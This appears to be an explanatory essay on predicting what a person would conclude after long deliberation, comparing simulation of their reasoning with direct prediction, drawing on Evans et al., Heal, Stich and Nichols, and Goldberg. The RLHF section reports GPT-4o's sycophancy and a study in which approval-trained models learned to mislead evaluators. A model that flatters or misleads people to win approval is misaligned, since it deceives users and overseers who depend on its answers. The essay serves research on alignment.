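# Predicting what a person would conclude after long deliberation: simulating the thinking and the alternatives

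## What is to be predicted, and why anyone wants to predict it

A slow judgment is a person's answer to a question after extended reasoning, research or discussion, and a fast judgment is their answer to the same question after seconds of thought. The two often agree. A student can immediately reject a video lecture that has no sound, but might need to spend an afternoon checking sources to find that a useful-looking lecture is full of errors.

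Much of the work that people would like to automate consists of slow judgments, such as a doctor's advice after a thorough examination or a juror's verdict. Interest in predicting such judgments is strongest in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Several alignment proposals would have an AI system act on what a person would conclude after days or years of careful thought. Nobody can wait that long for each decision, so the system needs another way to find the conclusion.

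Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) turned this into a concrete task in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. The group worked at Oxford and at Ought, an organisation that looks for ways to use machine learning in deliberation. They count a judgment as fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. Their distinction between fast and slow judgments resembles the one psychologists draw between intuitive "System 1" and analytical "System 2" thinking. But they classify judgments by how long they take and whether the person uses outside information, not by the type of thinking, so a quick piece of analysis still counts as fast.

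### Moscow and the clock

One question in the study was, in effect, whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the smaller angle, in degrees, between the hands of a clock at 1:45 was below 15,000,000. Participants could not look anything up, and they answered with a probability from 0 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

At 1:45 the minute hand points at the 9, which is 270 degrees clockwise from the 12. The hour hand is three quarters of the way from 1 to 2, and each hour is 30 degrees, so it is at 1.75 × 30 = 52.5 degrees. The angle between the hands is 270 − 52.5 = 217.5 degrees one way and 360 − 217.5 = 142.5 degrees the other, so the smaller angle is 142.5 degrees. Moscow has about 12.5 million inhabitants, so the product of the angle and the population is about 1.78 billion, more than a hundred times the limit. The statement is false and the ideal answer is 0.

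Rough inputs are good enough here. Someone who forgets that the hour hand moves between hours, and leaves it exactly on the 1, gets an angle of 120 degrees and a product of 1.5 billion. Someone who thinks Moscow has only 5 million people still gets a product above 700 million. People are more likely to go wrong by not multiplying at all. Because 15,000,000 looks like the population of a large city, a person in a hurry may recall "about 12 million", notice that this is less than 15 million, and answer yes.

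More time will often fix that, but it doesn't fix every mistake. An imaginary participant, Dana, has no idea after 15 seconds and answers 0.5. She then uses the roughly four minutes the study allowed. She works out the angle correctly, multiplies 12.5 by 142.5, and gets about 1,781, but forgets that the 12.5 stood for millions and concludes that the result is below 15,000,000. She now feels sure, and her final answer of 0.95 is further from the truth than her first.

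Evans and colleagues write a person's answer as h(q, u, t), the judgment of person u on question q after time t. For the Moscow question, h(q, Dana, 15 seconds) = 0.5 and h(q, Dana, 4 minutes) = 0.95. The task is to predict h for a large t from limited data, which may be h for a small t, other people's answers, or only the question and some facts about the person.

How h changes as t grows varies from question to question. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk by Evans on the same project, gives the example of Alice, who has to assess political claims. On Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the government of Massachusetts, Alice says 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute and 20% after about five minutes. She goes back up to 25% after nine minutes, and after long research (Evans suggests five days) she reaches 0%. On another claim she stays at 50% for the whole nine minutes and ends at 20%. Her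 early answers show which way her judgment will move on the first claim but not on the second.

### Three different targets

Suppose somebody asks a machine for "Dana's considered answer" to the Moscow question. The request is ambiguous, and people discussing the subject easily slip from one meaning to another.

It could mean what Dana would in fact conclude. That is h(q, u, t) for some large t, and it comes to 0.95, slip included. A prediction of this kind is open to test: give Dana the four minutes and see. (On another day she might keep track of her millions, which puts a limit on how well anything can predict her.)

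It could also mean what she would conclude under better conditions. If a friend had told her to check her units, Dana would have said 0. This answer is counterfactual, and somebody has to decide which conditions count as better. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a demanding version, in which someone points out a person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, and the person has access to all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like. Alignment could then mean agreement with the answer the person would give at that point, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell are unsure whether the concept is well defined for real people. They point out that human moral judgment comes from a messy mixture of processes in which reasoning has only a limited part. Removing a person's errors may therefore not leave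 a consistent reasoner.

Finally, the request could mean the correct answer, which is 0 whatever Dana thinks. Modest improvements in her conditions are enough for her to reach the correct answer to a sum like this one, but that does not hold for every question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives two counterexamples in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A few days of thought will not tell anyone exactly how much Mars weighs unless they have the relevant data or can collect it. And a four-year-old's considered view of political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Adults with plenty of time can fail too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and missed over half of the critical errors.

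In his talk, Evans responds to the objection that we should predict the truth instead of what Dana would conclude. He says the judgments of real interest depend on preferences, for which there is often no objectively true answer. For example, whether Dana should move to another city depends on Dana's preferences. Experimenters use sums and political claims as stand-ins for such questions because they can mark the answers.

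Preferences add a further difficulty, because a person who deliberates for long enough may end up wanting different things. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI should be aligned to if someone's moral preferences shift over time. The answer depends on whether the shift is a legitimate change of mind, which deserves weight, or random variation, which does not, and the two can look alike in the data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by the person's preferences at the end of it, and acknowledges that the verdict then depends on which end point one picks. Similarly, h(q, u, t) depends on t, which has no natural last value, so choosing an hour, a week or a century settles part of what "considered" means.

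Most alignment proposals call for predicting the answer a person would give under better conditions. Experiments can score predictions only against the answers people actually give, or against the truth. So experimental results on predicting real people bear only indirectly on the proposals, and a method can predict one kind of answer well and the other badly.

### Why alignment researchers want the slow judgment

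Developers commonly train conversational AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Most of these ratings are quick. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists biases that probably affect them, including a tendency to agree, too much weight on whatever came first or last, and shortsightedness. It notes that people would not endorse some of the resulting decisions if they reflected more deeply. Training on these ratings also teaches the model to satisfy the biases.

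In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field as a whole, arguing that what users prefer in the moment is a doubtful guide to what will benefit them over time.

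*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides experimental evidence as well. People judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human approval. On question answering, 71% of the evaluators made more mistakes about the trained model in one version of the experiment and 76% in another. On programming the share was 90%, though the average increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Laziness does not explain the question-answering result, since evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the training. But three minutes is already slower than a snap reaction, and the experiment does not show how much longer people would have needed to see through the answers.

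Evans argues that clicks, advertising revenue and quick approval all correlate with slow judgment, so a system that maximises one of them may do well by the slow standard at first and then diverge from it. This happens because the system selects for the measure it maximises. If it picks whichever of five possible actions gets the most quick approval, it will usually pick a decent one. If it searches millions, it will find the few that look best at a glance, and actions that merely look good will be heavily over-represented among them. The gap between fast and slow judgment therefore matters more as systems become more capable.

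The alternative is to have the system take whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. Christiano defends a design like this in *Abstract approval-direction*, partly because it requires less reflection than one might fear. A person might have to learn more than humanity yet knows to judge a whole possible future, but needs only the information the AI has to judge a single action well enough to guide it. If the AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the person only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it given the AI's evidence, thinking for at least as long as the AI can.

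Another, more hopeful motive is to build machines that exceed human abilities while people can still follow what they are doing. Evans and colleagues suggest that a machine could achieve this by making thousands of human-like slow judgments every second. Making fast judgments at that rate would not give the same benefit, because each one would still be a snap reaction.

The obstacle is the time deliberation takes. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, estimates that a single slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million judgments would take five million hours, or 2,500 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, whereas a million 30-second judgments would take about four years. A method that learns from finished deliberations needs people to carry them out, so longer reflection makes the training data even slower to collect. Christiano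 expects this to limit such training to reflection lasting about a week, and he considers it an open question whether a week leaves people well enough informed.

The wish to predict what people would conclude after long deliberation is older than RLHF. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give a very powerful AI. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision and the wish for whichever box holds the diamond his volition, so a helper who gives him box A has not really helped. For humanity as a whole, he proposed that the AI should act on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. His example of "thought faster" amounts to a slow judgment,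 in which someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see and prefer a much simpler way.

Proposals of this kind are called indirect normativity. They specify an AI's goal in terms of what people would conclude under good conditions, without listing any values. Yudkowsky recognized that the extrapolation might fail because Fred's volition might be unpredictable, contradictory, or so far from his present views that he could not understand it. If things became too chaotic, the AI was to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky did not specify how the AI would get from knowledge of Fred to Fred's volition. He wrote that it does "something complicated" and then produces the answer.

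### Four ways to get at the answer

Simulation predicts a conclusion by running a model that goes through steps like the person's. A simulation of Dana would recall a population, place the hands of the clock, multiply, and drop the millions where she does.

Direct prediction uses the question and facts about the person to predict the conclusion, without reproducing the person's reasoning. A model trained on many people's answers might put Dana at 0.9, without calculating an angle, because people with her record tend to make mistakes with large numbers.

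Amplification answers a hard question by combining many short judgments, each made by a person or by a model trained on people. In its idealised form, HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. For the Moscow question, one helper would estimate the population, another would estimate the angle, and a third would check the units. The combined answer would probably be 0, which Dana would give under better conditions but not on her own.

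The remaining approach is to act on probabilities about the conclusion without determining what it is. A 2012 proposal by Christiano takes this approach, defining an AI's goal through a process of reflection far too long to run. If a system estimated a 70% chance that Dana would conclude yes, it would look for an action she could accept either way, or one worth taking at those odds.

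## The case for simulating the person's thinking

Simulating Dana's thinking is a little like testing a model plane in a wind tunnel, a comparison from Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology* (1992). An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or by putting a model in the tunnel and watching. The tunnel test requires a little theory, because the engineer has to know which properties of the plane to copy. But it doesn't require a full theory of airflow, and it can reveal behaviour that nobody expected.

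### Three grades of simulation

Simulations differ in how much of the person they copy. The most literal kind, whole brain emulation, copies the brain. A scanner would record Dana's neurons and the connections between them, a computer would simulate the signals passing through them, and the emulated Dana would read the question and think about it. This wouldn't require a theory of how people multiply or lose track of units, because whatever makes Dana drop the millions would be in the copy. A faulty copy would probably be easy to spot, because a badly wired brain is more likely to produce nonsense than subtly wrong opinions. The method also has an ethical drawback, since a good copy might be someone whose welfare counts.

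Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines a brain's behaviour, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience.

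A cognitive model copies far less. It is an explicit account of the mental steps behind a judgment, such as what the person recalls, what they compare, and when they stop thinking. Psychologists often use the diffusion model, which treats a yes-or-no decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at 0, drifts towards one answer at an average rate v, and varies randomly around that drift by an amount σ. The person answers yes when the total reaches a, and no when it reaches −a. It follows that

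P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/σ²)).

If a, v and σ all equal 1, the chance of a yes is 88%. A more cautious person, who waits until the total reaches 2, says yes 98% of the time but takes longer. The model has so few quantities to estimate that a modest number of answers is enough to fit it to one person. But the equation contains nothing about Moscow, so to get Dana's answer, a modeller would have to spell out how she recalls a population, pictures a clock, multiplies and loses a factor of a million, and then do the same for every other subject she might consider.

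The remaining option is to train a model (a step model, for short) on examples of the steps. People say or write down each thought as it comes, and the model learns to predict how these records continue. Evans and colleagues suggest collecting such records by having people make their reasoning explicit or by logging their web searches. A language model suits the job because it already predicts text piece by piece. A step model needn't resemble a brain, and nobody has to write rules of thought for it.

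### Sampling one thought after another

A step model supplies the probability of each possible next thought, given everything that came before:

p(next step | question, person, steps so far).

Getting from there to a conclusion is a matter of repetition.

1. Give the model the question and whatever is known about the person, such as records of their earlier thinking.
2. Draw a next step at random according to the model's probabilities, and add it to the steps so far.
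3. Repeat until the step drawn is "stop and give this answer", or until the person's time would have run out.
4. Note the answer, delete the steps, and start again.

Running the simulation many times gives a distribution of conclusions, provided the steps are drawn at random. If the model always took the most likely thought, all the runs would be identical, and a slip that Dana makes one time in three would never appear.

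The probability of a chain of thoughts is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability that Dana reaches a given answer is the sum over all chains that end in it. There are too many chains to add up, so the runs serve as a sample. If a share p of N runs end in some answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 runs and half a point for 10,000. More runs reduce this sampling error but don't correct faults in the model.

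On the Moscow question, one run might begin with "about 12.5 million people", get the angle right, and continue with "12.5 times 142.5 is about 1,781". Suppose Dana's records show that she likes to shorten large numbers and often forgets to restore them. The model might then give a probability of 0.6 to "1,781 is far below 15,000,000" and 0.4 to "that's 1,781 million". This run samples the slip and stops a step later with an answer of 0.95. Another run samples the correct continuation and stops at 0. A third goes from "12.5 million" to "less than 15 million, so yes" and stops at 0.8 without multiplying.

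If one run in ten takes that last route, about 10 of 100 runs will end at 0.8, 54 at 0.95 and 36 at 0. The average is 0.59, but no run ends there. The distribution is more useful than the average because it shows that Dana will probably end up confident and is more likely than not to be wrong.

The runs also show where Dana goes wrong, so we can estimate what she would conclude under better conditions. For example, we can add the thought "check the units" after the multiplication and run the rest again. If most runs now end near 0, we can estimate that Dana would give an answer near 0 if a friend reminded her to check. This is a large part of the case for simulation, because most alignment proposals need to know what a person would conclude under better conditions, and often nobody can observe that. But the estimate depends on how well the model predicts Dana's reaction to reminders, so the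 training records would have to include people reacting to them.

### Heal's argument that one has to think about the subject

Simulating the person's thinking would be unnecessary if there were an easy way to predict the conclusion without it. Philosophers have argued about whether there is one, as part of a dispute over how people understand each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the modern simulation view began with two papers in 1986, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal, but had forerunners in David Hume's and Adam Smith's writings on sympathy. Gordon and Heal both opposed the "theory-theory", which holds that people predict one another by applying a largely unconscious theory of how minds work.

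*Replication and Functionalism* (reprinted as Heal, 2003) contrasts two strategies for understanding other people. In the functional strategy, we treat people much like stars or clouds, as complicated objects whose inner workings we infer from what they do. In the replicative strategy, which Heal finds much more plausible, we reproduce the other person's thinking in ourselves.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that working out what a banker will think draws on one's own ability to think about banking. She compares this to thinking about possibilities. Wondering "what if the bank raises its rate?" takes the same ability as believing that it has, with something added. Heal rejects the theory-theorist's view that bank rates and other people's thoughts about them are separate subjects. If they were, each would call for its own body of knowledge, as bank rates and looking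 after babies do.

Heal accepts that people know some general psychological truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire, can't be predicted from these truths alone. Heal says one has to entertain those beliefs and that desire oneself and follow their implications. A theory that could make this prediction without simulation would need to solve the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI of specifying which of the things a reasoner knows are relevant to a question. It would also have to cover what happens when other things are not equal. Theorists have no general solution to these problems, and Heal thinks it would be remarkable if everyone picked one up unconsciously in early childhood. She suspects that no such theory is within human reach, but acknowledges that she hasn't shown this.

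*Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal, 2003), first published in 1998, separates two claims that had been conflated under the name "simulation". One is an empirical hypothesis about machinery in the brain. The other, which Heal called co-cognition, is that in ordinary cases thinking about another person's thoughts requires thinking about what those thoughts are about. Heal held that this second claim could be known without experiments.

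Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply with a counterexample. Pam belongs to an exotic religion whose vocabulary means nothing to Jack. He hears that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine her friend Sam's "Clear", and that Sam's karma has been "prigilated". Jack can't tell whether Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear. Then he hears more of her beliefs, which amount to rules that prigilation makes a person ineligible for a certain protection and that bekongs succeed against anyone without it. Now he can predict that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, though he still doesn't know what a Clear is.

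Heal replied that Jack at least shares Pam's logic. So Nichols and Stich added a believer whose logical words are also foreign to Jack. If Jack is told that members of the sect who have believed something of the form "p blip q" for three days come to believe "blap q", he can predict the new belief from form alone. Nichols and Stich agree that people would be lost in everyday life without thinking about the same things as others, but say nobody ever denied this.

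The example shows that co-cognition isn't strictly necessary. Jack succeeds without it because somebody gave him a short list of all the rules he needed. Nobody has such a list for Dana's views on whether to move to another city. Predicting those views takes some grasp of rents, jobs and friendship.

Heal's argument applies only partly to machines. She doubts that a *humanly knowable* theory could predict specific thoughts, but a network with billions of adjustable numbers could contain regularities that no human could state or learn. Her argument gives good reason to think that a predictor needs knowledge of the subject the person is thinking about. It doesn't show that the predictor must take the same steps in the same order as the person. Whether long reasoning can skip steps is partly a question about computation.

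### Biases that people fail to foresee

Stich and Nichols base their objection to the simulation view on an advantage of simulation, which is that someone can run one without understanding how the original works. In their words, "what you don't know won't hurt you". If human decision-making has a quirk that nobody has noticed, the simulation will have it too, and the prediction will reflect it. So if people predict each other by running their own minds on imagined beliefs and desires, they should foresee each other's quirks, but Stich and Nichols give examples where they don't.

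In one experiment, shoppers rated the quality of several identical garments, such as nightgowns, and could keep the one they chose. They strongly preferred the garments on the right, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. Most people who hear about this experiment expect that they would see no difference and pick at random. In another experiment, people bought lottery tickets for $1 and could later sell them back. Buyers who had taken the ticket they were given asked for $1.96 on average, while buyers who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich described this situation to large classes of undergraduates, and almost nobody predicted the difference.

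People also mispredict what others will believe. Experimenters convinced people that they were good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the evidence was made up. Many still believed in their talent, and so did observers who had watched the procedure. A generation of social psychologists had assumed that explaining the deception afterwards would undo it. Stich and Nichols think all these mistakes are easy to explain if people predict each other with a theory, because the theory has gaps.

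Heal replied by narrowing her claim to cases where one thought leads rationally or intelligibly to the next, as Stich and Nichols (1997) report in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. Being on the right of a table is no reason to prefer a nightgown, so she wouldn't expect anyone to foresee that preference by simulation. Stich and Nichols reject this reply. They argue that, by any ordinary standard of rationality, the division between cases people predict well and cases they predict badly does not match the division between rational and irrational cases. They add that Heal has not explained any more technical standard.

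Even if Heal's restriction is right, it is a problem for predicting what a person will actually conclude, because a method that covers only rational steps would leave out Dana's missing millions. The restriction would matter less if the aim were to predict her answer under better conditions.

There is a better reply on behalf of machines. Stich and Nichols's evidence is about people who *imagine* being in a situation, and in their 1997 paper they distinguish this from actually being in it. If Stich wants to know what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, he can do the sum himself, and they agree that there is nothing controversial about that kind of prediction. An experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, which they describe, shows how far apart the two can be. People examined an engraved mug, imagined owning it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell. Then they received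 a mug and named a price again. The second price was systematically higher. (It follows that asking Dana what she would conclude after a week of thought is no substitute for the week.)

A good brain emulation would experience receiving the mug as its owner does, and whatever makes owners raise their price would operate in it, even if its designers didn't know what that was. A cognitive model includes only the quirks its designers know about, so their ignorance affects its predictions just as gaps in a theory would.

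A step model can learn the shoppers' bias toward the garment on the right only if the records show the layout of the table. If they also show which garment each shopper took, the model can learn that thoughts like "this one feels softer" tend to be about the garment on the right. The bias would then appear in its predictions even though no shopper ever said "I'll take this one because it's on the right".

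The simulation also has to stop when the person would. Heal pointed out that a decision can depend on something the person remembers only after a long search. If the simulation stops searching sooner, it can miss that memory and reach a different decision, even though the person would have taken every step it took.

### How errors build up

A long deliberation gives a simulation many chances to go wrong. Dana might think differently on another day, so a perfect step model would match her probabilities for the next thought exactly. Suppose a model's probabilities are off by a thousandth at each step, so that its next thought matches one of hers with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that a run stays faithful for n steps is 0.999^n, which is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000.

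If a person has a new thought every two seconds, 1,000 steps take just over half an hour. Ought estimated that a single slow judgment takes five hours, which would be 9,000 steps, and over that many steps the chance of a faithful run falls to about 1 in 8,000. A 90% chance would require no more than one error in about 85,000 steps.

These figures make simulation look worse than it is, because many departures from the person's thinking don't matter. A run that uses 12 million inhabitants instead of Dana's 12.5 million can still reach her answer. Errors matter only on points that the conclusion depends on, such as what happens to those inhabitants.

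Errors can also cause further errors. Researchers have studied this in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. The task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

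The square arises because the learner has seen only the expert's situations. A system that learns to drive from recordings of an excellent driver never sees the car with two wheels on the grass. Once it has drifted there, it may do the wrong thing at every step that remains. If the first mistake comes at step t, up to T − t + 1 steps go badly. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

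ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is no more than T²ε. With ε = 0.001, this sum comes to about 5 steps out of 100, but about 500 out of 1,000. For a step model, the equivalent of the grass is a page of notes that Dana would never have written. Nothing in her records shows how she would go on from there.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the learner never recovers. If it recovers from each mistake after about k steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly εTk, which grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. With ε = 0.001 and k = 10, a run of 1,000 steps would contain about 10 bad ones.

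People who think for a long time recover from many of their mistakes because they check their work. They redo a sum, notice that two results conflict, or come back the next morning and find an argument less convincing. A simulation that reproduces this habit can recover in the same way. Suppose that at each step, a run on the right path goes wrong with probability 0.001, and a run that has gone wrong returns to the right path with probability 0.01. The share of runs on the right path then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. Without checking, it would be about 37% after 1,000 steps and still falling.

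But checking improves the prediction only if it brings the simulation closer to what the person would think. Dana doesn't notice her slip. A simulation that checks more carefully than she does will answer 0, which is correct and would be her answer under better conditions, but is a bad prediction of what she will say. On questions of preference, there may be no single answer that checking would bring the runs back to. One run might start with the friends Dana would leave behind and another with the salary she would gain, and they could reach opposite conclusions without either containing a mistake that a check would find.

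Errors may also be correlated. If the model is slightly more patient than Dana, it will be too patient in every run, and neither checking nor averaging will remove the error.

Better training can reduce drift. Ross and Bagnell propose methods in which the expert shows what to do in situations the learner has reached, so that total error can grow more nearly in proportion to the number of steps. For a step model, that would mean giving Dana a half-finished deliberation from one of its runs and asking what she would think next. This would take more of her time, and she would be continuing reasoning she had read, which is not quite the same as continuing her own.

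### Recordings of people thinking

Simulation gets more training examples from scarce data. A five-hour deliberation gives a direct predictor only one conclusion to learn from. If the person has one thought every two seconds, the same deliberation gives a step model 9,000 examples of how a thought follows from earlier ones, and a million examples would take about 560 hours of recording. Examples from one session are closely related, so they teach the model less than 9,000 unrelated ones would. Even so, a step model could learn a great deal from a set of deliberations far too small to train a direct predictor.

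Few such recordings exist. The data Evans and colleagues collected contain the probabilities each person gave for a question at up to three moments, but not the steps of their thinking. For sums like the Moscow question, those moments came after 15, 75 and 255 seconds. Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems, but transcribing and coding the recordings by hand took so much work that samples stayed small.

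Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, in which the player has to reach 24 by doing arithmetic with four given numbers. They used language-processing software to transcribe the recordings and map the options each player tried. The software's coding agreed only moderately with that of human coders. This is a large sample for a think-aloud study, but it covers a single puzzle. There seems to be no public collection of similar size in which people think for hours about politics, careers or where to live.

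AI models write out plenty of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can't fill the gap by itself. Developers train these models largely to reach correct answers. A good model will restore the millions on the Moscow question, so its reasoning is a poor guide to what Dana would do.

Longer recordings would still leave things out. People can't report influences they don't notice, as the shoppers showed, and having to talk may change how they think. A week of deliberation also includes sleep, conversations, and hours spent on other things, after which a person may see the question differently without being able to say why. A step model trained on half-hour sessions would have to fill in those periods without any data on them.

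## The case for predicting the conclusion directly

A direct predictor estimates a person's probable answer without simulating the thinking that leads to it, so it doesn't have to fill in nights of sleep or forgotten conversations. It also avoids the small errors that can build up over 9,000 simulated steps, and it doesn't need recordings of anyone thinking.

### Regular conclusions from irregular thinking

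The approach relies on conclusions being more regular than the thinking that leads to them. Suppose a man spends a month choosing a flat. Nobody could predict his thoughts on a given evening, which might be about traffic noise, something his sister said or the colour of a kitchen. But his last four flats were each the cheapest he could find within 20 minutes of his office, so he will probably choose the cheapest flat within 20 minutes again. His thoughts could come in many orders and still lead him to the same choice, because he keeps returning to the rent and the commute.

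Other conclusions depend heavily on the path the deliberation takes. A juror might change her mind because she happens to reread one sentence of a witness statement on the third day. A direct predictor could at best estimate how often jurors change their minds in cases like hers. Direct prediction is therefore most promising where the same considerations would come up however the deliberation went.

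Even there, few finished conclusions are available to learn from, so Evans and colleagues suggest supplementing them with faster judgments. In 1,000 hours, people could make 200 five-hour judgments, or 100 of those and 60,000 judgments of 30 seconds each. Some fast judgments don't need to be collected, because sites like YouTube and Reddit already record what people click on and like.

A fast judgment is useful because it already answers the same question as the slow one, in the same form. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and improves that answer if left to run. The comparison fails for long calculations, where a person may have no idea of the answer until they finish.

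Other people's answers to the same question are also an easy source of evidence. Music services use a technique called collaborative filtering to predict how someone will rate a song from the ratings of people with similar tastes, without needing a theory of why anyone likes it.

### Goldberg's formulas for clinicians

Psychologists were predicting experts' judgments with simple formulas long before machine learning became common. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could also compare the ratings with the diagnoses.

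The psychologists believed that the task called for reading patterns, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. Goldberg's formulas ignored patterns altogether. For each psychologist, he fitted an equation of the form

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁,

where x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores on the questionnaire's 11 scales. He chose the weights b that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses.

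The formulas' output correlated with the psychologists' ratings at 0.77 on average. Goldberg also cites ten years of research in which similar formulas predicted the ratings of many kinds of judges about as well as the judges' own ratings of the same cases on another day did. Psychologists call such a formula "paramorphic", meaning it can reproduce a person's judgments without describing how the person makes them.

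The formulas also agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 versus 0.28. Of the formulas, 86% agreed better than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% still agreed better than their psychologist.

An equation that Goldberg takes from earlier work shows where the advantage came from. It splits a judge's correlation with the truth into two parts:

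r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₛ is how closely the judge's formula fits the judge's ratings, and Rₑ is how closely the best possible formula of this type fits the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the judge tends to be right when departing from the judge's formula. The correlation between the judge's formula and the diagnoses is G·Rₑ.

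On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the psychologist, the first part is 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is 0.05, for a total of 0.29 (0.28 without rounding errors). Departing from the formula lowered the typical psychologist's score by 0.07 through inconsistency and raised it by only 0.05 through insight into patterns.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or distraction affect the ratings. A formula doesn't vary this way, so it comes closer to what the psychologist would say under slightly better conditions, even though Goldberg never observed anyone under those conditions. But it keeps the psychologist's consistent errors, such as always giving too much weight to one scale.

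Goldberg's formulas could also have beaten the psychologists without capturing their judgment. Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that formulas can outdo clinical intuition even with poorly chosen weights, such as equal ones, and a formula with equal weights contains almost nothing about the particular clinician. The correlation of 0.77 with the psychologists' own ratings is therefore better evidence that Goldberg's formulas predict people than the fact that they beat the psychologists.

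The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better still, correlating 0.35 with the diagnoses. Fitting a formula to this average did not improve on it (0.33), probably because averaging had already cancelled out the psychologists' day-to-day inconsistencies.

Goldberg's case suits direct prediction better than long deliberation usually does. Someone had already reduced each patient to 11 numbers, and a psychologist with 861 patients to rate can't have spent long on any of them. Dana's decision about moving has no such numbers, and she won't make it often enough for anyone to fit weights to it.

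### Fermi sums and political claims

Evans and colleagues wanted data on questions that take more thought. Existing collections of film reviews, verdicts and referees' scores contain slow judgments, but no fast judgments by the same people. They also don't record how long each judgment took, so a referee's score might reflect ten minutes of reading or two hours. So the group built a website to collect its own data.

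It used two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist known for his rough estimates, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. The Moscow question is one example, and a simpler one is whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the Politifact task, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, such as the claim that a congressman had "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants". Fact-checkers at the website Politifact had already ruled on each statement. Participants could search the web in the Politifact task but not in the Fermi task.

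Everyone gave a fast answer to each question and could then revise it twice. The time limits, counted from the start of the question, were 15, 75 and 255 seconds for Fermi and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for Politifact. People could move on early, so a "slow" answer to an easy question might have taken less than 30 seconds.

The group had difficulty finding people who would try hard. It ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, but struggled to design a payment scheme that discouraged both looking up the answers and entering 50% every time. For the main study, it used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

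The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and a third of those judgments were slow. The Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. In both tasks, half the participants answered five questions or fewer.

The group then hid some of the slow judgments and tested how well various algorithms could predict them. It scored the algorithms by mean squared error, the average over all hidden judgments of

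(actual slow judgment − predicted slow judgment)².

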